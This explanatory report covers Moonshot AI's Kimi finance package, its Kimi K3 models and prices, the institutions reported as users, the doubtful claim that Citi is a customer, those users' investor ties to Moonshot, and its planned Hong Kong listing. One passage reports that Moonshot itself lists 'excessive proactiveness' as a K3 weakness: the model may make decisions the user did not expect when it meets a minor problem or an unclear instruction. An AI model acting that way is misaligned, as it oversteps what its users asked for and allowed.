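# Moonshot's Kimi for finance and its reported use by Citi and Sequoia China

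## What Moonshot launched in September 2026

Kimi for finance is a set of data connections, ready-made task instructions and safeguards that the Chinese company Moonshot AI added to its Kimi assistant on 17 September 2026. It is designed to help banks, brokers and investment funds collect figures from filings and databases, build spreadsheet models and draft reports. Moonshot said at the launch that dozens of financial institutions were already working with its products, and press reports named some well-known ones.

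### The company and its models

Moonshot has operated from Beijing since 2023. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) lists among its backers the technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, and HSG, the venture capital firm formerly called Sequoia China. Investors valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion in December 2025 and at about $50 billion in October 2026. The later figure comes from a Bloomberg report cited in China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

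Kimi is the name of both the assistant and the models that power it. The newest model at the time of the finance launch was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. It uses only a small share of them on any one piece of text. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model contains 896 "expert" blocks and activates 16 at a time, which keeps down the cost of running such a large model.

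Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones, and their makers charge by the token. K3 launched at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, feeding it a long annual report of 200,000 tokens would cost 60 cents, and a 5,000-token summary would add about 8 cents. K3 can process a million tokens at once, enough for several such reports.

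Costs rise when the model works as an agent, carrying out a job in several steps with software tools. It might search the web, open a file, run a calculation and use the result to decide what to do next. In one of Moonshot's demonstrations for K3, an agent produced an interactive study of 42 years of the market for custom AI chips. It made more than 2,800 web searches and page fetches, drew on 87 quarterly reports, and revised its work in over 120 rounds. Each step can involve processing earlier material again, so Moonshot charges only 30 cents per million tokens for input that its servers still hold from a previous request.

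Moonshot AI also lists "excessive proactiveness" as a weakness, which matters for this kind of work. When K3 encounters a minor problem or an unclear instruction during a task, it may make a decision the user did not expect. Moonshot advises customers who need an agent to stay within firm limits to write those limits into its instructions. Most financial institutions presumably need such limits.

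K3 is an open-weight model, which users can download, run on their own computers and adapt, as the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) explained, whereas the maker of a closed model keeps it on its own servers. Moonshot put the K3 files online on 27 July. They total 1.56 terabytes, and the licence restricts some commercial use, which is why Moonshot avoids the term "open source", as Willison (2026) pointed out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. Open weights appeal to banks because confidential documents can stay on the bank's own computers. But Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more AI chips, so in practice this is an option for large institutions, or for smaller ones that rent the hardware.

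K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached customers on 23 October, and its weights followed in early November. It costs $2 and $10 per million tokens, a third less than K3. On OfficeQA Pro v2, a test of work with financial documents, it scored 64.4%, against 62.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 54.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

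### The package

Moonshot announced the finance package on its WeChat account. 张 reprinted it for the financial news site Wallstreetcn as *Kimi金融行业方案来了！中信、中金等数十家机构已落地*. The package has three parts, some more finished than others.

The first is data, which Kimi can query from more than ten outside sources, including the Chinese data suppliers Wind and Eastmoney, the American firm S&P Global, and the news services Cailianshe and Caixin. Two more sources cover company registrations, court cases and regulations. Some of this was in place by June, when Moonshot began testing its desktop program with professional finance databases linked to it, as 站长之家's *月之暗面通用型本地Agent Kimi Work宣布内测* noted at the time.

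Next come nine skills. A skill is a packaged set of instructions and tools for one kind of task, so that the user need not explain from scratch what, say, a valuation model should contain. The nine cover:

- financial models
- research reports
- slide decks
- dynamic charts
- comments on company results
- maps of analysts' consensus forecasts
- reviews of a portfolio
- a morning briefing on the user's holdings
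- companies that are seeking a listing in Hong Kong

Moonshot says it wrote them with working analysts, fund managers and investment bankers, and that it chose tasks with stable steps and a settled standard for the result. Starting with such tasks is sensible because a reviewer can check a results comment or a slide deck against a known pattern. This choice leaves out less regular parts of the job, such as deciding whether to invest.

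The remaining part is a list of five compliance measures: sorting data by sensitivity, protecting personal information, authorising each call to a tool or data source, having people review the output, and keeping records for audit. Moonshot says it is building these measures with the broker CSC Financial and that the two have tested them in a pilot. It does not list them among the things every user can install, so someone who adds the nine skills to an ordinary Kimi account may not get these safeguards.

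### Dozens of institutions

Moonshot said that dozens of institutions were developing their business with Kimi models, Kimi's enterprise version or the Kimi Work program, or were building finance products jointly with Moonshot. Some of the coverage made a more specific claim. In the summary above the reprint, 张 wrote that dozens of institutions were already using the finance package itself. The Singapore newspaper 联合早报, in *月之暗面推出金融解决方案 数十家机构采用*, also reported that dozens had adopted the package, and named the state bank ICBC, CSC Financial, the fund manager E Fund, Sequoia China and the venture fund ZhenFund. The report that adds the US bank Citi is doubtful, because it is a short aggregator summary and neither Moonshot's announcement nor 联合早报 named Citi.

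"Use" can mean many things here. A broker whose programmers send requests to K3 is using a Kimi model. Read literally, so is a bank that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines and sends Moonshot no text. A fund that pays for two seats on the enterprise plan is using the enterprise version, even if its employees mostly translate emails with it. CSC Financial's use is much more extensive, with an agent connected to its internal systems and tested on real bond reports. In its text, Moonshot does not break down the dozens of institutions by type or say how much use is needed for one to be counted.

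The package went on general release on the day of the announcement, and the news reports appeared that afternoon. But Moonshot said its skills had already worked on real tasks at banks, insurers and investment firms, so some institutions evidently had parts of the package early. The others were probably customers for Kimi's existing products.

### Ways to get it, and prices

Moonshot offers the package in four ways, which 第一财经's *月之暗面Kimi发布金融行业解决方案* (2026) also listed on launch day. The simplest is through kimi.com, where any user can install the nine skills and the data plugins.

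Kimi Work is a program for Windows and Mac computers. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Work* (2026), it reads files on the user's machine, operates the browser, runs code and can split a large job among as many as 300 agents at once. Unlike the website, it can open the folder where an analyst keeps spreadsheets. Kimi Code is the version for programmers, who use it from a command line or inside their code editor. Its data plugin, described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi Datasource*, lets developers ask for share prices or economic indicators in ordinary language, without a separate account at a data supplier.

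Hosted agents are for companies that want an agent to run around the clock inside their own systems or products. An agent needs software around the model to execute its code safely, control its permissions and resume work after a crash. Moonshot estimates that a company may spend months building this software, and offers to run it instead. The service was in a test version at the finance launch and formally opened on 5 November, with eight finance templates for jobs such as tracking new listings and monitoring positions. A company copies a template into its own project space and connects its research archive or private databases, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi发布托管智能体服务* (2026).

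A hosted agent costs ¥0.072 for each hour its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) runs, plus the cost of the model's tokens and each plugin call, according to IT之家's *Kimi Hosted Agents 托管智能体发布，将 Harness 作为云端服务提供*. The hourly charge for an agent that never stops comes to only about ¥52 in a 30-day month, so a company's bill will depend mainly on how much the agent reads, writes and looks up.

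Moonshot AI's *Pricing details* lists the individual subscription prices below for customers outside China, and its *Membership Pricing and Plan Overview* lists those for customers in China. All prices are as of 19 October 2026. Annual subscribers pay the full price upfront.

| Plan | International, monthly | International, annual | China, monthly | China, annual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | not offered | not offered | ¥49 | ¥468 |
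| Plus | $19 | $180 | ¥99 | ¥948 |
| Pro | $39 | $372 | ¥199 | ¥1,908 |
| Max | $99 | $948 | ¥699 | ¥6,708 |
| Ultra | $199 | $1,908 | ¥1,399 | ¥13,428 |

Every plan except Go includes Kimi Code. Otherwise, the more expensive plans mainly allow more work per month. Each plan has one pool of credits, metered by tokens, that Kimi Work, Kimi Code and the website's research tools all draw on, according to Moonshot AI's *Membership plans overview*. A subscriber who has an agent write a long research report may therefore have few credits left for the morning briefings. Unused credits expire at the end of the month. On 20 July, days after K3 came out, Moonshot told users that it could not yet sell its new plans because it lacked the computing capacity, according to Moonshot AI's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026).

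The enterprise version, Kimi Business, costs ¥4,200 per seat a year, with a minimum of two seats. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Business* lists the dollar price as $599 per seat. Buyers get a workspace separate from their staff's personal accounts, tools for managing members, and a promise that Moonshot will not train models on their data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Business Enterprise Overview* describes the product as suitable for small and medium-sized companies and caps each purchase at 150 seats. That makes it an odd fit for a bank the size of ICBC, which would more plausibly pay by the token, run the model weights itself or negotiate a custom contract.

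### The turn to business customers

Moonshot took an early interest in finance. In May 2025 it signed an agreement with Caixin, a Chinese publisher of financial news. *Caixin Media Partners With Moonshot AI to Integrate News Content Into Kimi* (Caixin Global, 2025) reported that Kimi would draw on Caixin's articles to answer financial questions and link to them. Users still needed a Caixin subscription to read the full articles. The September package similarly gives answers that users can trace to a supplier they already trust.

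A second venture, a Kimi credit card, had more to do with marketing. Moonshot, American Express and the state-owned Agricultural Bank of China issued it on 10 July 2026. Cardholders can put their points towards a Kimi membership at a 20% discount, but points can cover at most half of the price. The three companies also spoke of later tying a customer's credit limit to an allowance of tokens. *独家｜Kimi首张AI原生信用卡敲定美国运通、农业银行，未来将探索智能体支付* (李, 2026) cites a person familiar with the project who called it mostly a brand tie-up, comparable to one Kimi had done with a coffee chain. A bank can put Kimi's name on a product without any of its analysts using Kimi, so being listed as a Moonshot partner doesn't show that a bank uses Kimi for analysis.

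李 also reported that more than 70% of Moonshot's recurring revenue came from its API, which other companies pay by the token to use when their software sends requests to the models. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the business side, had said in late June that API revenue was up 400% and that finance was among the industries becoming important customers.

On 10 September, a week before the finance launch, Moonshot started a partner programme to reach more business clients. It forms joint teams with IT service firms and sends engineers to work at the client's offices. The first partners were Teamsun, Kingsoft Cloud, Asiacom, AsiaInfo and Chinasoft International, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI Expands Enterprise Push Through IT Services Partnerships* (2026). The American software company Palantir invented the role of the engineer who works at the client's offices, and OpenAI and Anthropic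 have since built similar teams. Moonshot differs in sharing the staffing with partners who already have the clients. 聯合新聞網's *月之暗面揪伴 助企業導入AI* reported that Moonshot thought models had become capable enough that the main obstacle was now fitting them to a company's existing data, software and access rules.

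## Citi in the reports and in the announcement

The only known source for the claim that Citi uses Kimi is a short summary that the news aggregator NewsBytes published on the day of the launch. NewsBytes named two users, Citi and Sequoia China. Neither Citi nor Moonshot is known to have confirmed or denied that Citi is a customer, and NewsBytes is not known to have issued a correction.

### The lists of customers

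Much of the English coverage of the launch drew on a story by the American broadcaster CNBC, and the Russian technology site CNews based its account on the same story. CNews wrote that Moonshot counted investment banks, funds and venture firms among Kimi's users, but that the only clients identified were Sequoia China and China International Capital Corporation (CICC), a Chinese investment bank. NewsBytes also named Sequoia China, but gave Citi as the second name instead of CICC.

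CNBC looked into one Western bank, Deutsche Bank, whose Beijing branch head, Samuel Fischer, appeared in a promotional video for Kimi and spoke of a turning point for the industry. CNBC could not establish whether Deutsche Bank was a client, and the bank declined to comment. If CNBC had named Citi, CNews would probably have mentioned it, since a confirmed Wall Street customer would have been much bigger news than a manager's appearance in a video. It would also have suited the CNews article, which was about a Chinese company getting access to Wall Street's data during a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

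The Chinese-language outlets named more users. 聯合新聞網's *月之暗面搶進金融服務 快速跟上OpenAI、Anthropic腳步* has the longest list, adding the venture firm IDG Capital, the payments company Ant Group and Moonshot's backer Meituan.

| Institution | NewsBytes | CNews, from CNBC | Wallstreetcn | 联合早报 and 凤凰网 | 聯合新聞網 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Sequoia China | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
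| CICC | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| CSC Financial | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| ICBC | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| E Fund | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| ZhenFund | – | – | – | yes | – |
| IDG Capital | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Ant Group | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Meituan | – | – | – | – | yes |

A gap in the table proves little by itself, because the Chinese outlets were picking examples from dozens of institutions and each left out names that another printed. ICBC, one of the world's largest banks, is missing from even the longest list.

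Still, the nine institutions other than Citi are all Chinese, and 联合早报 wrote in its opening sentence that dozens of "Chinese institutions" had adopted the package. An American bank would have stood out among them, and a Chinese journalist choosing four or five names to impress readers would probably have included it. If Citi or Moonshot preferred to keep the relationship quiet, Moonshot would presumably have left the name out of its launch material too, and NewsBytes would have had to learn of it some other way.

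The names probably come from a chart image in Moonshot's announcement, which Wallstreetcn reprinted. Moonshot describes its institutional users as leading brokers, commercial banks, venture capital funds and suppliers of research data, and shows them in the chart. The text names only CSC Financial, in the part about the pilot. Citi's absence from the text is therefore weak evidence, because ICBC and CICC are absent too. A text search cannot find names inside an image, and no outlet is known to have typed out the whole chart.

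### Four similar names

Four of the names that matter here are easy to mix up in English.

| English name | Chinese name | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | 花旗 | American bank |
| CITIC | 中信 | Chinese state-owned group; the broker CITIC Securities carries its name |
| CICC | 中金 | Chinese investment bank |
| CSC Financial | 中信建投 | Chinese broker, Moonshot's partner in the compliance pilot |

A Chinese reader would be unlikely to confuse Citi with any of the others, since 花旗 shares no characters with their Chinese names. In Latin letters, however, "Citi" is "CITIC" without its last letter, and "CICC" also has four letters, mostly the same ones. If there was a mix-up, it most likely happened in translation or in English.

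This is an inference, but a person or program summarizing the CNBC story could have misread CICC as Citi. That single mistake would explain why NewsBytes' summary pairs Citi with Sequoia China, the other client in CNews's account of the CNBC story.

The error could also have started from 张's Chinese headline for the Wallstreetcn reprint, which shortened 中信建投 (CSC Financial) to 中信 (CITIC) and put it next to 中金 (CICC). Translated literally, the headline has "CITIC, CICC and dozens of institutions" using the package, and a careless reader could have mistaken CITIC for Citi. The article is timestamped 15:26 on launch day, so NewsBytes could have seen it. But 张 did not name Sequoia China in the headline or the summary, so NewsBytes would have needed another source for that name. The misreading of CICC is the simpler explanation.

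CITIC Securities, a separate firm from CSC Financial, also appears in the coverage, but as an analyst. 第一财经 reported on 23 September that the firm had discussed the finance package in a research note and recommended that investors watch Kimi and similar model makers. Its analysts repeated Moonshot's figure of dozens of institutions without saying that their own firm was one of them. The report appeared six days after NewsBytes' summary, so it is unlikely to have caused any error there. But it could lead someone who searches for 中信 and Kimi together to mistake CITIC Securities for a customer.

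This doesn't prove that NewsBytes made a mistake, since it may have had information that the other outlets lacked. But its article is a short summary of other people's reporting, so it is unlikely to contain exclusive information.

### What Citi is known to use

Eleven days after the Kimi launch, Crosman (2026), in *Lending, coding, manual work*, called Citi "an aggressive customer of and investor in AI companies". A bank that buys this much AI could well have tried a Chinese model somewhere, but the suppliers publicly linked to Citi are American.

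The best-documented case is Citi Sky, an assistant for customers of Citi's wealth business. According to Google Cloud's *Citi Wealth Unveils "Citi Sky"* (2026), Citi developed it on Google's platform for building agents, with Google's Gemini models and a talking avatar from Google DeepMind. It can remind a customer that a certificate of deposit is about to mature, or pass on market views from Citi's investment office, in English or Spanish. Citi planned to introduce it in stages to US Citigold customers from summer 2026. Citi also showed the assistant it had built with Google at its annual fintech forum in Hong Kong, according to the local newspaper The Standard.

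Citi has a tool for its staff called Citi Assist, which answers questions about the bank's policies on matters such as risk and compliance, and another called Citi Stylus Workspaces, which summarises documents and audio files. FF News reported that people across the bank use Stylus, from chief executive Jane Fraser to programmers and customer service staff. Citi has since added agent features to it, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Adds Agentic Platform to Streamline Workflows*. In another article, FF News reported that generative AI routes callers through Citi's telephone system and summarises each call afterwards, and that Citi treats language models from the big cloud companies as a core part of such tools.

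Some of this work resembles the document reading that Moonshot offers to speed up. Citi used AI to cut a document review for opening accounts from 60 minutes to 15, as part of a plan to automate 50 compliance-heavy internal processes, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Used AI to Shrink a 60-Minute Document Review to 15 Minutes* (2026).

Citi probably uses Anthropic's Claude as well. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 all use Claude. Citi should be among those ten, though this is inferred from its size. The article gives stronger evidence of use for Barclays, which runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude. Nobody has published a task, a team or a figure for Citi's reported use of Kimi.

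The closest overlap with Kimi's finance package is Arc, Citi's own platform where its developers build agents, which it introduced on 30 April 2026. The Paypers' *Citi launches Arc AI agent platform for financial services* gives the example of a private banker preparing for a client meeting. A team of agents would gather the portfolio data, analyse market trends and model scenarios, which is close to what Kimi's skills for portfolio reviews and morning briefings do. Citi says it will monitor every agent on Arc and be able to audit the agents' actions. It opened the platform to developers first and plans to widen access later, as Vietnam Investment Review's *Citi entering next phase of AI integration* also noted. Citi says more than 80% of the 180,000 employees with access to its AI tools use them regularly.

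A bank that already has all this has less need to buy a finished package from Moonshot. But Arc does not rule out Kimi, because the models behind its agents may come from outside suppliers, and Citi's descriptions of Arc do not identify them. Citi's developers could in principle also have tested K3's downloadable weights without any announcement. A bank has much less reason to publicise an experiment by a few programmers than a product for customers, such as the one Citi and Google announced. Citi's silence about Kimi is therefore stronger evidence against a large, official deployment than against a small trial.

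### Citi's business in China

The strongest reason to take the claim seriously is that Citi is expanding in China, where Kimi's data sources and skills would be most useful to it. One of Citi's regional heads told Reuters, in an interview that The Standard carried in November 2026, that the bank's China-related business has grown by double digits for several years, among its fastest rates in Asia. Citi is helping Chinese companies that expand abroad manage currency risk and invoice customers in yuan. It has raised more than $40 billion for Chinese clients in global capital markets in 2026, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Citi wins approval for wholly owned securities firm in China*.

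That approval came on 23 October, five weeks after the Kimi launch. China's securities regulator allowed Citi to set up a wholly owned firm in Shanghai with registered capital of 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million). Global Times' *China approves Citi's wholly foreign-owned securities firm* reports that the firm may act as a broker, give investment advice, underwrite and sponsor share issues, and trade on its own account. Analysts and bankers in such a firm would read Chinese filings, build valuation models and write research on companies listed in mainland China. Moonshot wrote its skills for these jobs, and Wind, one of the package's data sources, is a standard source of data for them.

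Data rules could make a Chinese model even more attractive. Citi applied for the licence in late 2021 and then had to deal with changing Chinese data security rules and scrutiny from US regulators, according to The Business Times' *Citigroup wins licence to set up fully-owned China Securities unit*. If the new firm has to keep client information inside China, a model it can run on its own machines in Shanghai would appeal to it. This is speculation, and it doesn't consider the legal limits on a US bank's use of a Chinese model.

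The timing weakens this argument, because the securities firm was not in business when NewsBytes published its summary. After the October approval, Citi has six months to register the company and must then apply for an operating permit. 聯合新聞網 explained that the firm may not do securities business under its own name until it has the permit. The process could last into the spring of 2027.

The future firm already had employees. Citi planned to roughly double the unit's staff to about 100 by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Citi reportedly nears wholly-owned China brokerage licence approval*, implying that about 50 people were in place by September. They were preparing to win business from technology companies, including young AI and chip firms. Citi also has older mainland operations that need no new licence, including corporate bond underwriting, custody for Chinese funds, trade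 finance and currency hedging. Any of these teams could have subscribed to Kimi, and a couple of paid seats might be enough for Moonshot to count Citi as a user.

Kimi would be useful in parts of Citi, and people there could have tried it. That makes Citi's reported use of it possible, but it isn't evidence that the report is true. The same reasoning applies to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan or any other foreign bank with a securities business in China, yet no known report names them as users of the package.

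### What would settle it

The present evidence that Citi uses Kimi comes from one aggregator, NewsBytes, and a mix-up with CICC is the more likely explanation for the report. The claim is best attributed to NewsBytes, since Citi is not a confirmed customer. It would also be wrong to state that Citi does not use Kimi, because Citi has not said so and a small trial could easily go unnoticed.

The quickest way to check the Citi claim is to look at the customer chart in Moonshot's WeChat post. If it includes 花旗 or Citi's logo, Moonshot itself has claimed the bank as a user or partner, though it would still be unclear what the bank does with Kimi. If it includes only 中信建投 and 中金, a mix-up becomes much more likely, though the chart may not show every customer. CNBC's original wording would show whether NewsBytes changed a name.

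Only Citi or Moonshot can say whether anyone at the bank uses Kimi. They would need to specify the product and the office, because a licence for a team in Shanghai is very different from a contract for the whole bank. Moonshot may also have to describe its business customers in more detail soon. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reports that the company has filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong, and does not mention Citi among the banks working on the deal. A published prospectus could give audited revenue from business clients instead of just "dozens of institutions", even if most of those clients remain unnamed.

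## Sequoia China, CICC and other users with a stake in Moonshot

Of the nine institutions besides Citi that news reports named as users, six have ties to Moonshot. Sequoia China, the other user in NewsBytes' summary, owns part of the company, as do IDG Capital, ZhenFund and Meituan. Ant Group is linked to another shareholder, Alibaba, and CICC is one of the banks preparing Moonshot's stock market listing. The remaining three, ICBC, E Fund and CSC Financial, have no known investment in Moonshot or role in the listing. Both clients in CNews's account of the CNBC story, Sequoia China and CICC, are among the six with ties.

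### Sequoia China

Sequoia China is a venture capital firm, which means it buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them at a profit when they list or are acquired. Neil Shen and Zhang Fan founded it in 2005 as the Chinese arm of the Californian firm Sequoia Capital. It invested in some of China's most successful internet companies, including Meituan and ByteDance, and managed about $56 billion in 2023.

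In June of that year Sequoia Capital announced that it would split into three independent firms, one for the US and Europe, one for China, and one for India and Southeast Asia. Fortune (2023) reported that the firms would stop sharing profits by the end of 2023 and use separate brands by March 2024. Sequoia's leaders told their investors that a decentralised global business had become too complex to run, and that the shared back office now hindered more than it helped, according to AVCJ's *Sequoia shifts to independent partnerships, separate brands*. Politicians in both Washington and Beijing were objecting to American investment in Chinese technology at the time, but Sequoia denied that this was the reason for the split.

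The Chinese firm took the English name HongShan, often shortened to HSG. Its Chinese name, 红杉中国, stayed the same and translates as "Sequoia China", which probably explains why the old name still appears in English reports about Kimi. A reader could easily take it to mean that the Silicon Valley firm uses Kimi, but no known report says that it does.

Preqin's *Moonshot AI*, a company profile in a database of private investments, lists HSG as a current investor. Press reports also name it as a backer but don't give the size of its stake or when it first invested. At a valuation of $50 billion, even a 1% stake in Moonshot would be worth $500 million.

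Nothing is publicly known about how Sequoia China (HSG) uses Kimi. The claim that it has adopted the finance package comes from Moonshot, as 联合早报 made clear, and the firm is not known to have commented. According to CNews, Moonshot has said in general terms that its financial clients use Kimi to analyse and write reports. Moonshot's announcement also mentions tools for screening projects and for every stage of a private investment. A venture firm could use these to compare start-ups or check a founder's forecasts. HSG had about 300 employees in 2023, but it is not known how many of them use Kimi.

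### The other named users

| Institution | Business | Known tie to Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia China (HSG) | Venture capital | Investor |
| IDG Capital | Venture capital | Investor |
| ZhenFund | Venture capital | Investor |
| Meituan | Food delivery and other online services | Investor |
| Ant Group | Payments | Affiliate of Alibaba, an investor |
| CICC | Investment bank | Sponsor of the planned listing |
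| CSC Financial | Broker | Partner in the compliance pilot |
| ICBC | State bank | None known |
| E Fund | Fund manager | None known |

All three venture firms on the list are Moonshot shareholders. Reuters named IDG Capital as an investor in *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*, a report carried by The Straits Times, and Preqin lists ZhenFund as one. In May 2026 the Hong Kong financial site etnet named both, along with Sequoia China and two other venture firms, 5Y Capital and Capital Today. The news reports don't name either of those two as a Kimi user, or CPE, a Chinese private equity firm that invested in May. Moonshot therefore doesn't seem to have simply copied its list of shareholders, although the missing firms could be in the customer chart, which nobody has transcribed.

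Meituan joined the same round in May, which raised more than $2 billion. It is an unexpected user of a finance product, though 聯合新聞網's description of the users as "financial and related institutions" is broad enough to include it. Meituan also trains its own language models, and *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that it launched LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, in June. Meituan's use of Kimi would reflect well on Moonshot if the company pays for it on a large scale despite having its own model. If a few employees are just trying Kimi out, Meituan's stake in Moonshot is enough to explain that.

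Ant Group's tie to Moonshot is less direct. Ant grew out of Alibaba's payments business, and Alibaba has long held about a third of its shares. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's largest known backers, but Ant itself does not appear in published lists of Moonshot's investors, so it would gain little directly if Moonshot's value rose.

CICC has no reported shareholding either. Its interest comes from its work as a sponsor, a bank that vouches for a company's application to list shares in Hong Kong. A sponsor must investigate the company first. It earns fees for its work, and a satisfied client may hire it again.

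ICBC, E Fund and CSC Financial are not on any of these lists of investors and listing banks, but the lists are incomplete, so one of the three could still have a small or indirect holding. E Fund might also buy Moonshot shares for its funds when they go on sale, as any large fund manager might. CSC Financial has a different interest, because it is developing the compliance measures with Moonshot and will want the project to look successful. Its use of Kimi is also the only one of the nine that Moonshot has described in any detail.

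### The Deutsche Bank video

Deutsche Bank is not on any of the customer lists. In Moonshot's promotional video, Samuel Fischer, the head of Deutsche Bank's Beijing branch, said that AI companies that understand how finance really works and can keep data reliable and secure would be especially well placed to help transform the industry. In the remarks that CNews quoted, he did not say that his bank uses Kimi.

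Deutsche Bank was working on Moonshot's listing when it declined to tell CNBC whether it was a client. CNews did not mention the bank's role in the listing. Reuters had reported that role in early September, about two weeks before the launch, and Bloomberg later reported that the bank was a sponsor, alongside CICC and Goldman Sachs. Deutsche Bank had also declined to comment to Reuters.

Its silence therefore reveals very little. A bank preparing a confidential share sale usually avoids discussing the client publicly, whether or not its staff use the client's software. Fischer may have appeared because of that business relationship, because his branch is testing Kimi, or both. The video is good evidence that a senior manager at a Western bank was willing to be seen with Moonshot, but poor evidence that the bank is a customer.

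Goldman Sachs is also a sponsor of the listing, and Bank of America is the overall coordinator, which manages the sale of the shares. No known report names either bank as a Kimi user, and neither is known to have appeared in the video, so working on the listing evidently does not automatically put a bank in Moonshot's marketing. American banks may have had their own reasons to stay out of that marketing, given Washington's hostility to Moonshot.

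### Why the names matter before a listing

Moonshot's valuation has risen faster than its business record can easily support. It rose from $4.3 billion, passed $20 billion in May 2026 and reached $35 billion after a funding round in July, according to udn's *月之暗面傳啟動港股IPO 最快第4季掛牌*. By early October, Moonshot had closed its last private round at a valuation of about $50 billion.

Revenue has also grown quickly. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and regular usage over a year, passed $100 million in early March and $300 million by mid-June. It had reached $1 billion by August, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg still gave $1 billion as the current figure in October, so growth may have paused, or the two outlets' sources may have rounded differently. Investors in the last round valued Moonshot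 at about 50 times the $1 billion figure.

Moonshot expects $2 billion in revenue by December. finanzen.ch's *Moonshot AI vor dem Börsengang* (2026) argued that whether it gets there will probably decide the share price. Buyers will also want to know how much of the revenue is likely to last. Much of the growth up to June came from developers who pay to send requests to Kimi's models, according to Sing Tao Headline's *月之暗面Kimi新一轮融资启动 投前估值升至315亿美元* (2026). Developers can easily switch to another model, and they have good reasons to consider it. DeepSeek released a model in August that scored lower than K3 but cost less than a tenth as much per task, according to Cheng's *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*. Cheng doubts that any company can keep a technical lead for long, and sees K3's strong position as a reason for Moonshot to list while it lasts.

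Once a bank has connected an agent to its internal systems and taken it through a compliance review, changing supplier means redoing much of that work, so a customer list that includes ICBC and CICC is valuable to a company about to sell shares. People in the industry told a Chinese financial newspaper, according to 聯合新聞網, that finance is an important test of whether AI companies can make money, because research and banking staff are expensive and any time saved is easy to price.

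The institutions may contribute very little revenue so far. If 50 of them each bought the largest standard order of Kimi Business, 150 seats at $599 each a year, they would together pay about $4.5 million a year, less than half a percent of Moonshot's recurring revenue. Some will pay far more by the token, and others will have bought only a few seats. For now, the list probably matters more to Moonshot as a sign of future business than as a source of income.

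### Where the listing stands

Moonshot's confidential filing lets regulators examine the application before the public sees it. The Chinese technology publication LatePost first reported the filing on 2 September. Moonshot was then aiming to raise about $3 billion, and the listing could have come as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4*. Moonshot declined to comment on those reports. In October, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times put the listing in the first quarter of 2027 and the amount at up to $5 billion.

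To win approval, Moonshot has had to give up a structure in which investors held their shares through a Cayman Islands company. Reuters' sources said in September that it had to do this before it filed. In November, the Wall Street Journal's sources described the change as nearly finished, according to wallstreet-online. Moonshot buys back the investors' old shares, and they can then put the money into its main Chinese company. In May, etnet had reported that funds investing in US dollars would not have to leave, because Moonshot planned a joint venture structure open to foreign investors. HSG, IDG Capital and ZhenFund were therefore probably exchanging their shares in the same months that Moonshot presented them as customers.

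The first-quarter plans were still in place on 23 November, when The Straits Times published Bloomberg's report as *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*, but conditions had become much worse. Shares in Z.AI, a Chinese rival that listed in January, had fallen more than 85% from their June peak, and shares in MiniMax, another rival, had dropped below their issue price. The article cited a Financial Times report that China's securities regulator had informally told investment banks about a pause in new listings. Chinese regulators have also opened a data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could be awkward for Moonshot because it wants banks to trust it with client information.

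Thea Jamison, who runs the investment firm Change Global, said in the same article that investors had become more concerned with returns. That gives Moonshot more reason to show that serious institutions pay for Kimi.

### Lending a name and using the product

An investor can help Moonshot at almost no cost by letting the company name it as a user. A firm with a 1% stake could buy 150 seats of Kimi Business for about $90,000, and would recover that amount if Moonshot's value rose by less than 0.02%. HSG may have had a further motive. In August 2026 it was reportedly in early talks to raise at least $1.2 billion for a new fund that would invest partly in AI, and a successful Moonshot listing would be a strong advertisement for the fund. No one would have to lie, since a few paid seats may be enough for a firm to count as a user.

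But investors and sponsors also know Moonshot better than almost any outside customer. They have met its engineers and studied its accounts, and they can get help quickly when something breaks. Young software companies often sell first to people they already know, and some of those early customers become heavy users. Kimi also suits the work these firms do. Venture firms screen start-ups all year, and one of the nine skills deals with companies seeking a Hong Kong listing, which is part of CICC's daily business. Someone at these firms has very likely tried Kimi on a real task.

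Venture firms have more reason to be careful than other customers because they receive confidential plans from many companies, some of which compete with Moonshot. HSG has invested in ByteDance, which builds rival models, and would have to think carefully before letting anyone upload ByteDance's figures to Moonshot's servers. If HSG uses Kimi in earnest, it presumably has rules about which documents can be uploaded.

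The first evidence to look for would be paid contracts at the prices unrelated customers pay. A free account, or a discount that comes with an investment, shows much less. Next would be the share of potential users who use Kimi in an ordinary week. Renewals would be more convincing still, particularly after the listing, when shareholders have less to gain from endorsing Kimi. An institution that bought a one-year plan at the September launch will not have to decide whether to renew until September 2027.

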